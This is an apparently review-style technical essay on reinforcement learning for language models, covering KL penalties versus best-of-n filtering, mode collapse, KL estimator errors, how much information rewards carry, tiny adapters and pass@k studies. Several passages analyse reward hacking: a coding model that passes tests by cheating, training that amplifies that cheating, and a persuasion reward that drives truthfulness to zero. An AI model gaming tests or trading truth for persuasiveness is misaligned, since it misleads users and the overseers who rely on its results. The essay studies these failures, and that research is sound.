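At the same KL divergence, best-of-n and a KL-penalised policy can assign different probabilities to the answers, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 gives the reward-3 answer 15% of the time, for an average reward of 1.29 and a divergence of 1.29 nats. A KL-penalised policy with the same divergence gives that answer 38% of the time, for an average reward of 1.56.

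Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Anthropic that reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and they say that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain it. This may be because the reference model's scores are close to normally distributed. If they were exactly normal, the best policy at a given KL divergence would gain √(2·KL) standard deviations of reward, so a gain of two standard deviations would require 2 nats and a gain of four would require 8.

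No KL divergence figure in nats appears to be public for a chatbot deployed in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is a public training log from a GRPO run on the base model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty, which Lambert presents in *Lecture 10* as a healthy example. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

Any such figure would also need to come with the length of the answers, because the divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token reply and 200 nats over a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. Best-of-n sampling would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to reach 200 nats, yet a divergence that large might reflect only a slight change of style in every sentence.

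### Small divergences and rare behaviour

The opposite error is more worrying. A divergence can look small although the model now does something it almost never did before. If a behaviour has probability q under the reference model and training raises it to p, leaving everything else in its old proportions, the divergence is

$$p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a behaviour that starts at one in a million:

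| New frequency | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

Making the behaviour ten thousand times as common, from one in a million to one in a hundred, requires a KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats. Someone watching the KL curve during training would be unlikely to notice such a small change. Making the behaviour happen half the time requires about 6.2 nats, which is unremarkable compared with the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling.

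That measure is also misleading here. The bound reaches 6.2 nats at about n = 1,360, but 1,360 samples have only a 0.14% chance of including a one-in-a-million behaviour. Best-of-n would need nearly 700,000 samples per prompt to show the behaviour in half its answers. The same number of nats can thus correspond to a mild improvement across all answers or a drastic change in one rare behaviour. A low KL divergence is good evidence that most of the model's behaviour is intact, but not that any particular behaviour is.

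### Whether reinforcement learning differs from filtering

Filtering methods such as best-of-n leave the model unchanged and discard answers that score badly. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated on an online forum whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than filtering when the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. One participant tentatively argued that it isn't. With a KL penalty, training ends at the reweighted distribution above, and he saw no general reason why this would make the score a worse guide to quality than best-of-n does.

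A critic answered that training changes how the model produces answers. As an analogy, suppose the score X and the true quality Y are correlated and each follows a bell curve. Picking the sample with the highest X out of 1,000 also tends to give a high Y. Training might instead shift the average of X without changing the average of Y.

The KL penalty discourages breaking the correlation between X and Y. If the correlation is 0.5, the best of 1,000 samples has an X about 3.24 standard deviations above average and a Y about 1.62 above. The KL-penalised optimum with the same average X also raises Y by 1.62, at a KL divergence of 5.3 nats. Raising X by the same amount without raising Y requires 7.0 nats, so a perfect optimiser with a KL penalty would keep the correlation.

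Real training may not find the perfect optimum, and another participant gave an example of this. A model blends three components: one that tries to be true and persuasive, one that is true but not persuasive, and one that is persuasive without regard to truth. The reward measures only persuasiveness, so if the third component persuades best, training makes the model use only that component, and truthfulness drops to zero. Filtering the original blend's outputs for persuasiveness would have raised truthfulness too. The participant conceded that the example works only because such a model can't represent the reweighted distribution. How closely a large network can approximate that distribution is an empirical question, and nobody in the exchange had data.

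The size of scoring errors matters too, as another example from the debate shows. Suppose a model can write a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one nonsense sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 sentences, so the nonsense comes up about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, β must be above roughly 7,200 to keep the nonsense below half of all answers. At that setting, a normal sentence with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one with a reward of 0, so training has achieved almost nothing. The problem arises because training with a KL penalty responds to the size of the reward as well as its rank, and its severity depends on how extreme a reward model's errors can be.

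The strongest argument in the debate is that reinforcement learning regularly produces models with a KL divergence of 30 or more nats from the base model, while best-of-n sampling would need about 10 trillion samples to reach 30 nats.

 

Whether training or filtering can reach a kind of text depends on the combined probability of all the texts that would score equally well. A single text's low probability doesn't put it out of reach, since any particular page of ordinary prose is also extremely improbable. Reinforcement learning can move a model far because it works in rounds. If each round makes some kind of text 20 times as likely, ten rounds make it 10 trillion times as likely, and no single round has to find anything very rare. Filtering starts again from the same model every time, so a developer who draws 1,000 samples can't exceed 5.9 nats. A training run with a small penalty has no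 comparable ceiling. The participant who raised the point added that filtering 10 trillion samples wouldn't clearly be safe either. Much of filtering's apparent safety may come from the practical limit on how many samples developers can draw.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty for drift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some copies using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models lost much more of their old ability for the same gain.

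The divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In a toy task with handwritten digits, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

To find out why GRPO drifts less, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a plain version of REINFORCE trained only on correct answers both reached a given accuracy with a small divergence. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a method that learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers, moved the model much further. The methods that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model, and penalising wrong answers made little difference.

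With right-or-wrong rewards, the closest policy to the starting model that always succeeds is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −log p, where p is the starting model's success rate. This is 1.4 nats for a problem the model solves 25% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the network can represent.

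A policy can stay close to the original model and still behave badly, though. If a coding model passes the tests honestly 1% of the time and by cheating 0.1% of the time, the closest policy that always passes cheats in one answer out of 11. The team tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and did not study training on samples from an older copy of the model, which is now common in large runs.

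### Loss of variety

The formula for the best policy also shows how much variety survives training. For two answers A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

If a model starts out favouring one correct proof over another by 99 to 1 and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 whatever β is. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.01, the odds of the better proof against the other rise by a factor of 22,000, and the other practically disappears. Mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few kinds of answer, can therefore happen even when the optimiser solves the training problem correctly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues made this criticism in the title of a 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*.

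*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite from the same formula. It argues that the policy cannot collapse onto a single answer, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is true, but the probability can be tiny. In the three-answer example with β at 0.1, the reward-1 answer has a probability of 6 in 100 million.

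Researchers also disagree about what causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimises KL(π‖π\*), which averages over the policy's own answers, so the penalty for leaving out some kinds of good answer is small. The reverse, KL(π\*‖π), averages over the target's answers and heavily penalises any omission.

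According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the policy ends up with a single kind of high-reward answer even with a penalty. The formula doesn't predict this when rewards are equal, so the extra loss of diversity must come from the training process. Suppose, for example, that a policy has three answers, each with its own adjustable parameter: correct answer A at 40%, correct answer B at 10% and a wrong answer at 50%. The exact policy gradient raises each correct answer's parameter in proportion to its current probability, so A's initially rises four times as fast as B's. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, A has 95.8% and B only 3.2%. Filtering out wrong answers until the success rate reached 99% would have left B with 19.8%.

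The divergence in that example is 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64 for the same success rate. The policy has stayed near its starting point, much as *RL's Razor* predicts, but has still lost most of its variety. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case because it treats training as a series of complete projections, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate. In a real network, parameters affect many answers at once, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

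With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy can also multiply a rare correct answer's probability by at most 1/p, where p is the reference model's chance of solving the problem. If that chance is 25%, an unusual correct method that starts at one in a million can reach at most four in a million. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as limited exploration within the range of the reference model. The limit bears on whether reinforcement learning can add abilities at all.

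A different reward would change the outcome. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows, in a two-mode example, that a reward favouring outputs to which the reference model gives too little probability can produce a chosen mixture exactly. With β at 1, making the two proofs equally common would take 4.6 points of extra reward for the rarer one, but an ordinary checker gives both the same score.

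### Errors in the penalty itself

All of this assumes that training really optimises the objective with the KL penalty. Often it doesn't, because the code has to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Two estimators are common. For a sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

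K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence, but K1 is noisier and, unlike K3, can be negative. Training requires the gradient of the divergence, and an estimate that is correct on average may not give the correct gradient. The gradient depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO for RLHF does, or adds it to the loss, as GRPO does.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out all four combinations and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using maths problems with a checker.

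| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a different penalty | Stable |

Using K1 as a loss term does not push the policy towards the reference model. Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over samples from the policy, so the term only adds noise. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for the same reason.

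An example suggests why K3 is worse than K1 in the reward. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.15 under the reference model, and training has lowered it to 0.10. K1 is −0.41, so subtracting it from the reward gives the token a bonus, which pushes its probability back up. K3 is +0.09, so subtracting it penalises the token, and its probability can fall even further below 0.15.

K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, pulls each token's distribution towards the reference model but follows the other direction of the KL divergence, so the Bayesian formula doesn't strictly describe many GRPO runs that include a KL penalty. K3 in the loss trained stably, but K1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on maths with K1 in the reward, and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

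### Dropping the penalty

Early RLHF adjusted β during training. Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the controller would raise β by 2% per update, its maximum. Lambert reports that developers later returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. GLM-5's reasoning stage and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no KL penalty, and the Kimi recipes also have no reference model.

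Lambert's main explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so the penalty has less to prevent. His group tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out of the final recipe. For agents that take 20 or more turns, he considers drift from the policy that generated the samples a more pressing problem than drift from the starting model. Newer methods therefore discard tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampler and the trainer.

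A KL penalty can still help keep training stable when the samples come from older copies of the model. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on samples from copies that were 5 to 20 updates old. Runs without a KL penalty became unstable, while runs with the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss did not.

The success of recipes without a KL penalty weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. They observed that reinforcement learning degenerates without KL minimisation, while KL minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, and concluded that the KL term was responsible for RLHF's success. Their examples of degeneration came from older text-generation tasks, and reasoning models trained with checkers have not degenerated in the same way.

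Removing the penalty may also change less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. With β at zero, how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

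## How much information the rewards carry

One criticism of reinforcement learning is that its rewards carry little information, which limits how much a model can learn from them. The argument has three premises: a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, an episode can run to thousands of tokens, and next-token training gets a signal from every token. If all three hold, reinforcement learning provides thousands of times less information per token than pretraining.

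### One bit per episode

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is more likely, the average information is lower. If a model solves a problem with probability p, checking one attempt yields on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. At a 1% success rate, a success yields 6.6 bits because it is such a surprise, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and each failure yields only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08.

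Supervised training, by contrast, provides more information when the model is less likely to find the right answer itself. If a problem has a single right answer, which the model would produce with probability p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits.

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from checking one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
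| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 17 | 0.0002 |

If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about as much computation as the one before, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 spends most of its training at the low success rates in the table's lower rows. Developers avoid this by choosing problems the model sometimes solves.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company, derives the limit from the algorithm itself. The REINFORCE update is the advantage times ∇log π. The second factor depends only on the policy and the answer it sampled, so everything the update reveals about the reward function R has to come through the advantage, which is one number. If that number can take B distinguishable values, then

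$$I(\text{update};\, R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; H(\text{advantage}) \;\le\; \log_2 B$$

where I is the information the update contains about R. The size of the model doesn't appear. Thinking Machines add that this limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent's run can include compiler errors and search results, and an algorithm that trained the model to predict them could learn much more from each run.

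The other two premises are how many tokens an episode uses and how much information a token of pretraining text supplies. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and its May 2025 version about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For the long agent tasks that developers now train on, he guesses a million tokens per episode. A pretraining token can supply up to 16 bits at the start, when the model knows nothing, and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

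DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough check. R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes could supply at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. Assuming 3 bits per token, V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens supplied 44 trillion bits. If R1-Zero's episodes account for all 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1, they supplied at most 36 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining supplied 17 million bits per GPU-hour, about 460,000 times as many.

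The third premise is true only of text from outside the model. Pretraining provides so much information because other people wrote the text. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers also computes a loss on every token, but the model could already write those tokens, so the only new information is which answers passed.

### Training a very small part of the model

If the rewards carry so little, a small change to the parameters should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

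$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, and γ is a constant. At rank 1, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The team trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a simple policy gradient on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), trying a range of learning rates for each rank. Training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the parameters. The MATH run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, and earlier work estimates that a trained network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store nearly twenty times as much information as the rewards carried.

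On a larger and harder set of maths problems, Qwen3-8B improved almost identically with full training and with adapters of different ranks, and both methods produced behaviours such as backtracking and self-checking. In supervised fine-tuning, however, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the dataset was large enough. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, but they did not test this.

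A small adapter might also succeed for reasons unrelated to the number of bits. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with three kinds of reward: one per answer, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a teacher model. If capacity were the constraint, the denser rewards should have needed higher ranks. Rank 1 matched full training with all three, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity explanation is false.

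The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Each run had 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even at one bit per token the densest reward supplied no more than about 2.5 million bits. The rank-1 adapter had roughly a million parameters and could hold about 2 million bits. Capacity would hardly have been a constraint in any of the runs. The accuracy figures also come from only 100 test problems, too few to detect small differences between ranks.

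### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the adapter much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes a few of the strongest directions in each weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only how much of each random matrix to add, and all the layers can share the same numbers. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the whole update is 26 bytes.

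Training those 13 parameters with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. The GRPO run had about 90,000 episodes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. They produced a 208-bit update that accounted for most of the possible gain.

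Morris and colleagues explain the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning by what the model has to store in each case. A written solution contains both the method and many incidental choices of wording, with nothing to distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers repeatedly occur with high rewards, while the rest average out over many samples. However, the supervised runs used solutions from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

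The 15-point gain on GSM8K, an easy benchmark, probably overstates what training 13 parameters achieved. A second set of results in the same paper puts the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 88.2%, and measured from there the gain is less than 4 points. That baseline comes from another group's evaluation, so a different prompt or answer format could explain the discrepancy. If so, part of the 15-point gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected way.

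On harder tests, the smallest adapters leave a larger gap.

| Model and trained parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 parameters | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 parameters | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, untrained | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 parameters | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
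| All 7.6 billion | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gives the general-purpose model about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, but training 196 parameters gives the maths model less than a third.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making answers longer. Their results cover only mathematics.

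### Sparse updates

Reinforcement learning leaves many parameters almost unchanged, even when developers train all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters had not changed. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the team repeated two of the runs and froze every parameter that had not changed the first time, they got nearly the same models, with equal or better accuracy.

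Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a smaller change may be lost in rounding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, and most of the sparsity vanished. Using a test suited to the format, they found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged in newer models.

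Studies from 2026 agree that the sparsity of weight updates depends on numerical precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds that sparsity is weak in 32-bit storage and increases as precision falls. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next, but small changes accumulated in a 32-bit copy until they were large enough to alter the 16-bit weights.

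Rounding doesn't explain everything, since supervised fine-tuning changes far more parameters in the same number format, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found. Zhu and colleagues report that runs from the same starting model changed overlapping sets of parameters even with different data and algorithms. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. They also kept only the strongest direction in each matrix of changes from reinforcement learning, scaled it up to the size of the original change, and recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that these matrices have nearly full rank. The two results are compatible because a matrix can contain thousands of small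 independent changes even when one direction produces almost all of the improvement in performance.

We would expect small updates if the rewards carry few bits. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute them to training on text close to what the model already writes. These explanations are hard to separate, because such text also contains little that is new to the model. In either case, the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour changed, since changing thirteen parameters was enough to add 12.7 points on AIME.

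### The information in human rankings

A reward model gives a number with many possible values, so the one-bit limit doesn't directly apply to RLHF. If the policy gradient could distinguish 256 levels of advantage, each episode could supply up to 8 bits, and InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes could supply up to about 2 million bits.

Most of those bits could not be about people's preferences. K answers can be ordered in K! ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ K! bits, which is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. The limit for InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts is therefore between 150,000 and 610,000 bits of human judgement, or at most 76 kilobytes.

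Disagreement between labellers further reduces the useful information in a comparison. Suppose all labellers share the same underlying preferences, and each reports them correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors. Two labellers would then agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and a single comparison would carry only 0.37 bits about the shared preference.

The reward model stays fixed while PPO runs, so the policy can't learn more about the labellers than their rankings contained, however many episodes it trains on. It can still learn more about the reward model itself, including what that model learned in pretraining and where its scores are wrong. The amount of information in the rewards therefore doesn't measure how much of what the policy learned was useful.

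### Whether few bits mean a small change

The coding model discussed earlier cheats in one in 1,000 of its answers. If only cheating passes the tests, a thousand episodes yield about 11 bits on average, and picking out a one-in-1,000 strategy takes about 10. If training then raises cheating to 99% on every coding task, the policy has moved 6.8 nats on each task, or 6.8 million nats over a million different tasks. A few bits can have such a large effect because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt.

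The number of bits the rewards carry limits how many different results training could have selected. With b bits, training can distinguish at most 2^b reward functions, but the best policy for any of them may be very far from the starting model.

This limit is severe for arbitrary facts. A directory of 10,000 random ten-digit phone numbers contains about 332,000 bits. A model would need at least that many pass-or-fail episodes to learn it, and in practice far more, because a guess at a phone number has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being right. Next-token training on the directory gets a useful signal from every digit.

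Training can change a model's behaviour even when the reward carries no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that with random rewards, PPO's clipping still changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over tokens. Clipping at the lower limit raises the entropy, and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

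A low bit count therefore does not limit how much behaviour can change. It is still puzzling that so few bits can produce useful change, as they did when R1-Zero became very good at competition maths on less than a megabyte of rewards. One possible explanation is that the rewards bear directly on the goal, while most of the information in pretraining text has nothing to do with it. Predicting the next word of a discussion-board comment, for example, does very little for a model's mathematics. Ord similarly concedes that success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task and that much of the internet is of very limited value.

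This reply fits the result with 13 parameters, where supervised fine-tuning did worse although its examples contained more information. It also fits the failure of reinforcement learning on problems that the starting model almost never solves. A few relevant bits can select a strategy that the model already uses occasionally, but they can't teach it a language or a large body of facts. The reply also assumes that the reward is correct. When the cheating program passes the tests, the reward reinforces cheating.

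Ord offers a different explanation for how reasoning models succeed despite the low bit count. He suggests that reinforcement learning improves a narrower range of abilities. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but learning one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, so a better model improves even in areas nobody was testing. Ord expects fewer of these unexpected improvements as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

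*RL's Razor* gives Ord's hypothesis some support, since its GRPO models hardly changed outside the task they were trained on. However, a small amount of information can have a broad effect. The habit of checking an answer before giving it takes little information to select, and it could help with almost any problem. The hypothesis is more convincing for knowledge, where each new fact needs its own bits, than for general working habits.

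### A signal for every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives every token its own advantage, so a 10,000-token answer supplies 10,000 numbers instead of one for the whole episode. If an otherwise good solution goes wrong at token 300, the teacher can assign that token a very low probability, whereas a failed check would penalise all 10,000 tokens alike.

The dense signal depends on the teacher. *Iterative RandOpt* points out that replacing the teacher with a right-or-wrong checker turns the method into training on the model's own correct answers, which brings back the limit of one bit per episode.

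Gernitis cites a report by Thinking Machines that distillation was 50 to 100 times faster than reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, but his own experiment did not reproduce this advantage. From a starting accuracy of 37.5%, the runs with a correctness reward averaged about 52% after 100 steps, while those with distillation averaged 43%. The experiment put distillation at a disadvantage, because answers were limited to 1,536 tokens and the teacher's own answers averaged 3,211. Accuracy was also still rising when training ended. However, distillation rewards resemblance to the teacher, so it improves correctness only indirectly.

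Gernitis's runs with a reward for each reasoning step went much worse. Accuracy peaked at about 48%, then fell to zero, because the model learned to produce more and more plausible steps until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. Gernitis says this happened because his code split answers at every line break and added up the scores, which rewarded length and produced oversized updates. This reward carried more information per episode than a check of the final answer, but the step scorer, unlike the checker, had no correct answer to compare with.

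Distillation also can't create the knowledge it transfers. DeepSeek trained V4's teachers with GRPO, and at that stage they could learn no more than one bit per episode from pass-or-fail rewards.

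## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

A policy gradient can only reward answers that the model samples, so training may only select among the answers the model already gives, making some of them more likely. Or it may add an ability, so that the model solves problems it almost never solved before. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 90% is selection, while raising it from one in a billion to 90% is in practice a new ability.

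### Counting the problems a model can solve

The ordinary success rate, pass@1, rises in both cases, so researchers look at pass@k for large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If training only selects existing abilities, the starting model should catch up with the trained model once it gets enough attempts, but if training adds abilities, the trained model should keep its lead. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the success rates as follows.

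| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

Pass@1 nearly triples, but the model has almost lost Problem B, and only pass@128 reveals it.

Large values of k also make lucky guesses a problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be credited with solving about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024.

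The result also depends on how many samples are drawn. If training raises the per-sample success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, pass@1024 goes from 0.1% to 64%, which looks like a new ability. With ten million samples, both models would almost certainly succeed, and the same change would look like selection of an existing ability. And pass@k assumes that someone can identify a correct answer among the samples, which a user without a checker usually can't.

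### Base models overtake trained ones

The best-known test of this kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning with a checker. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME. They ran similar comparisons on code and on maths problems with images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

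With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems than their base models, in some cases nearly 30% more. The base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

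Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The AIME sample is very small, but the coding results support the same conclusion, since it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every unit test.

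In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The loss of variety described earlier explains some of this fall, but making the trained model's output as random as the base model's did not close the gap between them.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had no higher perplexity than the base model's own more typical answers. This evidence is weak, partly because it covers only two AIME problems. The average also can't detect whether an answer depends on a step the base model would almost never take. A single decisive step with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model would raise the perplexity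 of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

Distillation serves as a control. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

The study is also evidence that these methods are poor at selection. With six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The best and worst algorithms differed by only 1.3 points. Some of the 40-point gap must be due to luck, but the trained model was still unreliable at much of what the base model could occasionally do.

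### A few decisions in each answer

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They argue that training changes the model's choice at a few points in each answer and teaches it nothing else, an effect they call "sparse policy selection". They tested four pairs of models, each a Qwen base model and a version of it trained with PPO or GRPO. The base model wrote a solution, and at every token they checked whether the trained model would have given a different token a higher probability.

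The two models chose different tokens 1% to 4% of the time. In these cases, the trained model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model's predictions, and the differences clustered where the base model was uncertain how to continue. The trained model never chose a token outside the base model's top five, according to the paper's text, but the paper's table gives rates of 0.01% to 0.12%. The top rate is about one token in 800, and one token may be enough to start a different line of argument.

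Modest changes at each token can also add up to an answer that the base model would practically never give. At a disagreement rate of 1%, a 2,000-token solution contains 20 changed choices. If the base model would have made each of them 30% of the time, it would make all 20 about three times in 100 billion attempts. Many of those choices surely don't matter, so this calculation overstates how unlikely the base model was to reach an equivalent solution.

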